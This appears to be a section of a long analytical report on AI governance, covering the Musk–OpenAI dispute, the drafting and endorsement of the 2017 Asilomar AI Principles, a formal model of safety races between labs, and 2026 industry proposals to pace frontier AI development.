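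The dispute over dates shows why gradual change is hard to challenge, since a donor who objects to the first small change may have no case yet and one who waits until the breach is obvious may be too late. Musk claimed that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its profit cap. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, the judge twice refused to end the case early because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

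The exhibits also complicate Musk's position as the defender of a safety mission. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's proposed structure could give him absolute control. International Business Times reports that early in 2018 Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused. Brockman's private notes also reflect poorly on OpenAI's side. In late 2017 he wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and changed its form three months later, it would have been a lie.

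The founders seem to have sincerely feared concentrated power, since they also expressed this fear in private. But they disagreed about whom to trust with that power, and their early documents offered no neutral way to resolve the disagreement. Musk's claims were not based on the 2015 veto or the Charter's promise to stop competing, so the verdict leaves open whether a court would enforce either one.

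Outside supervision eventually gave part of the 2015 plan some legal force. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the foundation kept a 26% stake. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the change, agreed not to oppose it in return for terms that allow a safety committee of the foundation to halt the release of a model. These terms are much closer to Altman's original plan than anything the donors are known to have obtained.

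By contrast, OpenAI removed every reference to safety from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the organization's tax filings and found that the 2024 version had been cut to a promise that AGI would benefit "all of humanity". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of "safely" with the move to a for-profit structure. The terms agreed with the attorneys general probably matter more than the missing word, because state officials can act if OpenAI breaks them.

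### Did the outsiders help to start the race?

Critics say that the people who warned about AI helped create the companies they now fear. Altman endorsed a version of this in February 2023, though he seems to have meant it partly as a compliment. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

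The evidence that outsiders influenced DeepMind's founding is fairly direct. MIRI ran the conference, and Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel, who then supplied 70% of the first £2 million. Hassabis might have found another investor, but in 2010 few would have backed a company with no product that openly aimed at AGI. Outsiders influenced OpenAI mainly through ideas. In early 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk had also recommended the year before.

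Yudkowsky criticized OpenAI's launch more harshly than most critics did. He wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage the launch did to humanity's chances of survival. In his account, a spirit of cooperation had begun to form by 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico meeting, and Musk destroyed it by shifting the question to who should own the dangerous technology. He also objected to OpenAI's early enthusiasm for openness because he thought it made anyone who wanted to limit the spread of such systems look selfish.

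Private emails support his description of the motive. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, and in February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". It is less clear that OpenAI destroyed a working truce, since the Puerto Rico letter contained no request to slow down, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were competing for deep-learning researchers before OpenAI existed.

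OpenAI's effect on the speed of the race is clearest after the release of ChatGPT. Google had developed a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but held it back, partly over concerns about its mistakes and Google's reputation. After ChatGPT became popular, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's investor Microsoft, said he wanted people to know "we made them dance". This is good evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft led Google to release its chatbot sooner.

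Advanced AI might have arrived soon even without DeepMind and OpenAI. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google already had large models of its own. OpenAI probably hastened the public competition more than the underlying science. Nobody can measure by how many months or years it hastened either, because the decade can't be rerun without OpenAI.

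Open Philanthropy's grant is a weaker part of the charge. OpenAI had existed for over a year and had other wealthy donors, and a comment in the forum discussion rejects the idea that the grant created it. But if OpenAI would have done much the same without the money, the money also gave Open Philanthropy little power to make it more careful. To claim that it changed OpenAI's direction without speeding it up, Open Philanthropy would have to argue that Karnofsky's presence on the board mattered more than the money did.

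Karnofsky has defended the grant on different grounds. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, he accepts that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thinks OpenAI has set useful precedents and probably takes the risks more seriously than the company that would have existed in its place.

Some evidence supports him. DeepMind and OpenAI both hired safety researchers early and let them work together. Facebook's founders had no such worries about AI, and its AI laboratory did much less work in those years on controlling very capable systems. But Google, which also lacked a founder with these worries, was slower than OpenAI to release a chatbot. A company founded out of fear of AI can therefore do more safety research than its rivals and still take greater risks in what it releases to the public.

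Later promises are also uncertain evidence of care. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence. According to a comment in the same discussion, the computing power used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the pledged amount would be less than 0.1% of the total in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team for this research in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

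Comparisons with Facebook and Google can show how founders' fears changed a company, but the defence of founding OpenAI depends on what would have happened without it. If the field had been left to Google, development might have been slower and more secretive. If several start-ups with no interest in safety had taken OpenAI's place, development might have been just as fast and less careful. There is not enough evidence for either possibility to tell whether founding OpenAI made the world safer.

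The evidence is better on how new competitors arose. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with DeepMind's technology. Amodei and others left OpenAI to build Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after failing to gain control of OpenAI. All of these people feared AI but built it anyway, and each new laboratory gave the existing ones another rival to keep up with.

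## How the Asilomar AI Principles were written and who endorsed them

Founders and donors sought conditions from DeepMind and OpenAI, but each condition applied to only one company, so even if it held, that company's rivals would not have been bound by it. FLI tried to get people from all the leading laboratories to agree to the same text. In January 2017, it held a conference at Asilomar that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements about how people should develop and use AI.

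### From a long list to 23 principles

The conference was a sequel to the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a workshop for FLI's research grant winners, starting on 3 January, and a main conference from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. The sessions covered jobs, the prospects for human-level AI, superintelligence, law and ethics. A blogger who attended called the meeting partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He joked that the afternoon on superintelligence came between less controversial sessions so that sceptics could claim to have come for those.

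The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began drafting the principles well before the Asilomar conference. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views about how to manage it. They merged overlapping views where they could to produce a first set of principles. They then surveyed invitees for improvements and additions, and revised the set heavily.

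At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list. They proposed new principles, rewrote old ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all attendees on every version of each principle and kept only those that at least 90% supported, which left 23.

In his account of the group discussions, the blogger said most of the drafts were "generic platitudes". At his own table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral reasoning behind each one and steered the group to answers that seemed obvious afterwards. His friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to strong emotional investment, and his girlfriend told him that people at some tables nearly came to blows.

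### What a 90% rule does to the wording

FLI's attendance list has about 157 names. If everyone on it answered the final survey, sixteen objectors were enough to remove a principle.

A high approval threshold makes detailed principles harder to pass. Suppose a draft says that a developer must stop at a certain level of capability, wait six months and admit an outside inspector. If a different 5% of attendees objects to each of these terms, support falls to 85% and the draft fails, although 95% accept any one term. Vaguer wording can pass because each reader supplies the details, and the wording most likely to pass forbids nothing that anyone in the room was planning to do.

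Two computer scientists supported the principle called Capability Caution for nearly opposite reasons. The principle says that, without a consensus, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld of the University of Washington told FLI that he agreed because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might program an AI system to kill. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted safety researchers to assume that AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

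FLI could count both men as supporters, but their agreement did not establish what a developer should do. They would probably have disagreed if FLI had asked whether laboratories should prepare for superintelligence now.

The vagueness came partly from the 90% rule and partly from FLI's first list, which FLI had built from points on which earlier reports already overlapped. The rule still let in some controversial subjects. One principle mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" and another is about superintelligence, neither of which had appeared in the open letter from Puerto Rico. The principle on risks passed with the qualification that planning should be "commensurate with their expected impact", which someone who expects no impact can accept without planning anything.

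### What the principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. Five principles on research cover its goals, its funding, and how researchers work with each other and with governments. The topics of the thirteen principles on ethics and values include safety, privacy, the use of AI in courts, the sharing of wealth, and autonomous weapons. The last five, on longer-term issues, cover most of what MIRI and FHI had been worrying about.

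These five bear most directly on how a frontier developer behaves:

| Principle | Central words | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Race Avoidance | Teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Which standards, and what a team should do if a rival cuts corners |
| Safety | AI systems should be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible" | Who decides what is feasible |
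| Value Alignment | Goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values" | How much assurance is enough, and whose values count |
| Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be "subject to strict safety and control measures" | Which measures, and who checks them |
| Common Good | Superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization" | Who judges the benefit |

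Most of the principles use the word "should", and only three use "must". Two of those three are in the longer-term group and cover catastrophic risks and self-improving systems. Neither would have delayed any developer's product in 2017. The third forbids uses of personal data that "unreasonably" restrict liberty, but does not define the word.

The text sets no capability levels at which a developer has to test more, slow down or stop. It creates no duty to report an accident or a dangerous discovery. Under the principle on failures, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm, but the developer does not have to tell anyone. No organisation has the job of monitoring developers, and a signatory who ignores the text faces no penalty. None of the 23 principles specifies both a decision and a body that could refuse it, whereas Altman's 2015 plan for a veto at OpenAI specified both.

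The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals".

### Who attended and who signed

The leading companies sent senior people. FLI's programme and list of guests, together with the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), make it possible to identify many of them:

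- **DeepMind:** all three founders, with Jan Leike, Viktoriya Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Kareem Ayoub.
- **Google and its parent company, Alphabet:** Larry Page, Eric Schmidt, Peter Norvig, Ray Kurzweil, Nancy Chang and the lawyer Kent Walker.
- **OpenAI:** Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Paul Christiano, Ian Goodfellow, Catherine Olsson, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. Elon Musk, another of its founders, also came.
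- **Other companies:** Yann LeCun of Facebook, Tom Gruber of Apple, Andrew Ng of Baidu, Kate Crawford of Microsoft, and Guru Banavar and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

Leaving Musk aside, the first three groups total twenty people. Sixteen could have removed a principle, so the staff of Google, DeepMind and OpenAI could together have vetoed any they disliked. Nothing suggests that they voted as a bloc, but a principle that seriously threatened their employers' plans would have needed some of their votes to pass.

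Attending the conference did not mean signing the principles, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also invited the public to sign. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports endorsements from research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. It names Demis Hassabis, Gruber, Musk, Stephen Hawking and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, among the signatories. They signed as individuals, so a laboratory head's signature showed what he was willing to say in public but did not commit the company, its shareholders or his successor.

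Signing the Asilomar Principles counts as endorsement on the five-stage scale. The support from a research leader at Facebook went further than LeCun's signature on the Puerto Rico letter because the principles mention existential risk.

Published counts of signatures differ mainly because people kept signing for years. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and dated 31 January 2017, gives a total of over 1,500. FLI gave more than 3,800 at the end of August 2018. An undated and apparently older line below the principles on FLI's website lists 3,542 signatures, 1,200 from AI or robotics researchers and 2,342 from others, so about two thirds of these signatories came from outside the field.

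The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives the latest count of signatories, 5,720, in its list of open letters. A Californian resolution of June 2023, reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), gives 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which add up to the same number. FLI was still showing 5,720 after September 2025, so either hardly anyone has signed since mid-2023 or FLI has stopped updating the count. Its open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training the largest models, collected more than five times as many signatures.

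### How far it was an outside norm

People outside the laboratories controlled the beginning of the process. FLI chose the reports, wrote the first list and decided whom to invite. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that its researchers and advisers had helped develop the text. Bostrom's influence is clearest in the last principle, which closely follows the wording of the "common good principle" for superintelligence that he proposed in his 2014 book.

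Developers were involved from early on. Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Francesca Rossi of IBM held three of the seven places on the scientific committee, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind was one of the local organisers. Elon Musk, then also a leading figure at OpenAI, paid for part of the conference, as did Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. The invited developers then helped edit the drafts and voted on the result.

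The principles are therefore most fairly described as an outsiders' proposal that developers could amend and veto. Because developers had that power, endorsement was easy to get and is weak evidence of the outsiders' influence. A rule that most developers disliked at first and then accepted would have been a harder test, but the 90% threshold ruled out any such rule.

### Two resolutions in California

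Kevin Kiley, a member of California's State Assembly, introduced a resolution in April 2018 to endorse all 23 principles. He told Techwire, a news service, that advances in AI would shake the foundations of almost every area of policy, and that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles. Their signatures helped him present the text to other politicians.

According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. The Secretary of State filed it on 7 September. The filed text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), expresses the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" and imposes no duty on anyone. FLI described the resolution as legislation, but acknowledged in its announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies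 or regulations".

Another member, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution in June 2023. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August and that it went to the Senate's judiciary committee nine days later. Neither that record nor the bill-tracking entry for the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows any later action. AGORA labels the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but no recorded Senate vote supports this. The date is the last day of the legislative session, which may explain the label. On the available evidence, only the 2018 resolution completed its passage.

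The 2023 vote shows how easy it was to endorse the principles. The official analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no organisation for or against the resolution. The appropriations committees held back two other bills that year, one to create a state office for AI and one to set rules for automated decisions. The analysis also says the resolution does not specifically address the threat of extinction, which AI company chiefs had warned about that May. The committee apparently overlooked the principle on existential risks, which mattered most to FLI's founders, even though its analysis reproduces all the principles in full.

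### Later principles, and whether Asilomar shaped them

Over the next few years, many other organisations published principles for AI, including the Montréal Declaration, the European Union's expert guidelines and the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *Asilomar AI Principles* that people broadly recognise its text as "formative" for later efforts. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) severely criticise the Asilomar principles but agree that they came early and set an agenda for later ones.

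*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents and found that they converged on five themes: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed widely, however, on what the themes meant and how to apply them. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes, which added human control and safety, among others. Jessica Fjeld told Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which published her study, that documents had been "coming out hot and heavy from the private sector, governments, and advocacy groups" when the work began.

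Later drafters who covered the same themes as Asilomar could have copied them or reached them independently. Privacy and safety are obvious topics for any committee writing about AI. FLI itself collected its first list from earlier reports, so later documents may have drawn on those reports rather than on the Asilomar text. Some also had obvious causes of their own, such as Google's principles, which it published in June 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project.

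Asilomar's unusual content gives a better test of its influence, because a later text that discussed self-improving systems or superintelligence would be more likely to have borrowed from it. Neither study found a main theme on these subjects. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 are an exception, since they call for research on the risks of superintelligence and warn against a "malicious AI race". This seems to show Asilomar's influence, though the drafters could have taken both ideas directly from Bostrom. Most later documents, then, treated Asilomar as a text to cite and did not take up the part that outsiders had added.

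Counting themes can also hide differences in substance. Fjeld and colleagues found something about fairness or non-discrimination in all 36 documents, including the Asilomar Principles. But those principles contain no call for developers to prevent biased or discriminatory systems. A document could qualify if it included a promise to share the benefits of AI widely, which is a different demand and easier for a company to meet.

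### Objections to the guest list and to voluntary principles

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technology at Arizona State University, attended the meeting and was one of the first critics of the principles. He and Jack Stilgoe of University College London wrote in the *Guardian* that the principles were "good stuff" but also "rather Motherhood and Apple Pie" (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017, *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*).

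Maynard and Stilgoe explained their wider concern in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), recorded that autumn. Both thought that innovators tend to define risk in whatever way suits them. Maynard gave the example of a drug company that calls a very expensive drug low-risk because it has few side effects, ignoring that only a few rich people will be able to afford it. Stilgoe proposed treating decisions about technology as political and opening them to democratic discussion. Maynard added the commercial argument that companies that ignore the public run into opposition later. He also worried that too much attention to speculative dangers could make people miss smaller catastrophes closer at hand.

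Blue and Hogan argue that the process at Asilomar promoted concern for the distant future over present harms, left the public out and strengthened the industry's control of AI policy. They also find the wording vague and sometimes careless. For instance, the privacy principle gives people rights over data they generate but not over data others collect about them.

Their evidence is uneven. They put attendance at over 1,000, whereas FLI's list has about 157 names and IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, reports 150. They say Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, was absent, but she is on the list, as are Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. The charge that the principles neglect present harms is also too sweeping, since more than half of them concern ethics and values that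 matter for existing systems.

The criticism about exclusion still holds after these corrections. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who would soon publish a well-known study of racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, were not on the list, and the text has no principle on that kind of bias. The Slate Star Codex blogger noted that most guests were American or European and realised they lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. This weakens the Race Avoidance principle in particular, because a promise to cooperate has little effect on competitors who never heard it.

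FLI responded to some of the criticism. It published Weld's objection alongside the praise, gave Stilgoe and Maynard nearly the whole podcast, and invited readers in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* to disagree as long as they were polite. But it did all this after the vote, and the 23 principles in the Californian resolution of 2023 are the same as those of 2017. A defender could say that rival companies would not have talked at all unless the meeting was private. That may justify the privacy, but it doesn't explain why FLI never revised the text in response to later comments.

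The objection to principles without enforcement is more serious. Blue and Hogan cite several scholars who think companies publish ethical principles to avoid regulation and public scrutiny. FLI itself wanted tighter control of AI and later campaigned for it, but companies could still use its text for that purpose, because signing it let their leaders appear responsible without accepting any restrictions.

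A norm usually has to be put into words before anyone can enforce it, and critics can use even a vague promise against the people who made it. FLI did this in its March 2023 pause letter. It quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", called the principles widely endorsed, and complained that this level of planning was not happening.

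## Whether AI developers kept to the Asilomar AI Principles

Most of the Asilomar AI Principles are too vague for anyone to show that a developer has broken them. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* objects that, without transparency, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities reasonably.

Three principles concern conduct that has left a public record. Under Race Avoidance, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Under Recursive Self-Improvement, systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must have strict safety and control measures. The AI Arms Race principle opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It also matters whether anyone cited these principles when acting, because a developer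 that slows down out of fear of its own models is not necessarily following a norm that FLI proposed.

### The mathematics of a race

More than three years before the Asilomar conference, researchers at FHI had shown why Race Avoidance would be hard to keep. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled race dynamics, in which each developer cuts its safety effort for fear that a rival will overtake it. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model uses four quantities:

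- **Capability** (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety level** (*s*) is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
- **Lead** (Δ) is the best team's capability minus the second-best team's.
- **Enmity** (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0 it does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

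The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so taking more precautions (*s*) slows a team down. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can do one of two things:

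- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values that result at 1 − *e*. It therefore expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Overtake.** To make up for the lead, the second team has to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with roughly that probability, so it expects about *s* − Δ.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

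*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. The second team then gains nothing by overtaking, because its expected utility is 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the second team would cut its own to 0.3 to win, because it would expect 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from staying behind. The leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

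The leading team in this model would prefer to be completely safe, and it takes risks only because a less careful team would otherwise win. A safety-minded developer would face the same pressure.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, it rises to about 67%, because the teams are often close in capability and the leader then has to take large risks. AI developers know a good deal about each other's capabilities, since they publish test scores and sell their models to the public.

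Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggested that teams merge, which resembles what OpenAI later promised in its Charter. The Asilomar principle on Race Avoidance calls for similar cooperation, but signing it does not change how far ahead any team is, and it reduces enmity only if the signatories become less bothered by each other's success.

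The model leaves out a great deal, and its numbers are not forecasts. Nobody can measure a lead of 0.2, and real developers release one system after another instead of running a single race with one winner. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they gave every team the same enmity and modelled only the final outcome, not the steps towards it. They also assumed that every precaution slows a team down, whereas some safety research, such as training with human feedback, has made products more useful. The model includes no customers, courts or governments that could punish a careless team. Its teams also know how dangerous their own systems are, and a team that underestimated the danger would take even larger risks.

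### Laboratory staff ask for a way to slow down

Researchers had discussed joint restraint before 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that a laboratory should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey did not settle what a laboratory should do if its rivals carried on.

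In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight and proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). A critic writes in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that the pledge applied only if every rival did the same, so Anthropic would never have to keep it. This condition fits the race model, in which a leader that becomes safer on its own may lose.

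The following month, employees of several laboratories made the same point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

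The statement had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-founded the company, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 the day after the statement came out. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn's employee figures, in which signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Support was therefore much broader among senior researchers than among staff as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, whereas no frontier developer had endorsed the Asilomar principles as a company.

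Several people who had attended the 2017 Asilomar conference signed the employees' statement. A copy of the list of signatories by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Catherine Olsson, Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna. Anca Dragan, now a vice-president for AI safety at Google, also signed both the statement and the Asilomar Principles. In 2017 she had told the Future of Life Institute that "value alignment is a big one". The statement did not mention Asilomar, even though the Race Avoidance principle would have supported the employees' request.

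Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that fewer important people and laboratories would have signed a more strongly worded statement. FLI had faced the same trade-off at Asilomar, where the 90% rule favoured agreement over stronger wording.

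### Amodei's plan and the replies

Pressure on developers increased in September, when the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. The lawmakers urged the laboratories to work together because they thought coordinated efforts to control the pace of development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This was very close to the Race Avoidance principle of 2017.

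On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
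3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would address one weakness of the Asilomar Principles, which made nobody responsible for checking on developers.

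He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought FLI's 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense at the time, because that year's models could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying alignment on them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 models had become useful subjects, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument rests partly on what researchers can learn from building advanced systems, but it does not follow that the people who build those systems should decide when to slow down.

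Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to bring in evaluators with the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis also agreed that a slower pace was needed, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but warned against letting a few organisations control AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

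Competition law was one obstacle, because companies that agree to limit how fast they improve their products risk looking like a cartel. Amodei wanted the government to allow some forms of coordination. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work on shared safety requirements without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". By November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was advising laboratories on how to reduce the legal risk. The Race Avoidance principle had told competitors to cooperate actively, but it was written without regard to whether the law allowed this.

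Others objected to the companies' role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure made AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, saw the plan as an attempt by large companies to obtain rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Anthropic's position gives it a commercial reason to want rivals to slow down, but that alone does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

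The US government also objected to slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". In the race model, this is very high enmity towards a competitor close behind.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to doubt Bessent's conclusion. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely, for instance by training on their models' outputs. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also have less to copy. On this estimate, restrictions on American developers would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. That leaves more room for caution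 than Bessent allowed, although American companies would still worry about one another.

### A six-week delay

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

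The sacrifice is hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. It released new models on 9 November and went public ten days later, so its current business continued. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although stock-index funds also had to buy them that day.

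At least one of Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This does not show that Google cut corners, since a company can release models quickly and test them well. But no agreement required Google to slow down when Anthropic did.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes what leaders of the other companies said on the day of Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward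 without regulation.

Amodei's essay only partly satisfied critics who wanted a full stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called it a step in the right direction, but thought that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concluded that an international agreement was probably necessary. Amodei had written that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thought AI could be built safely.

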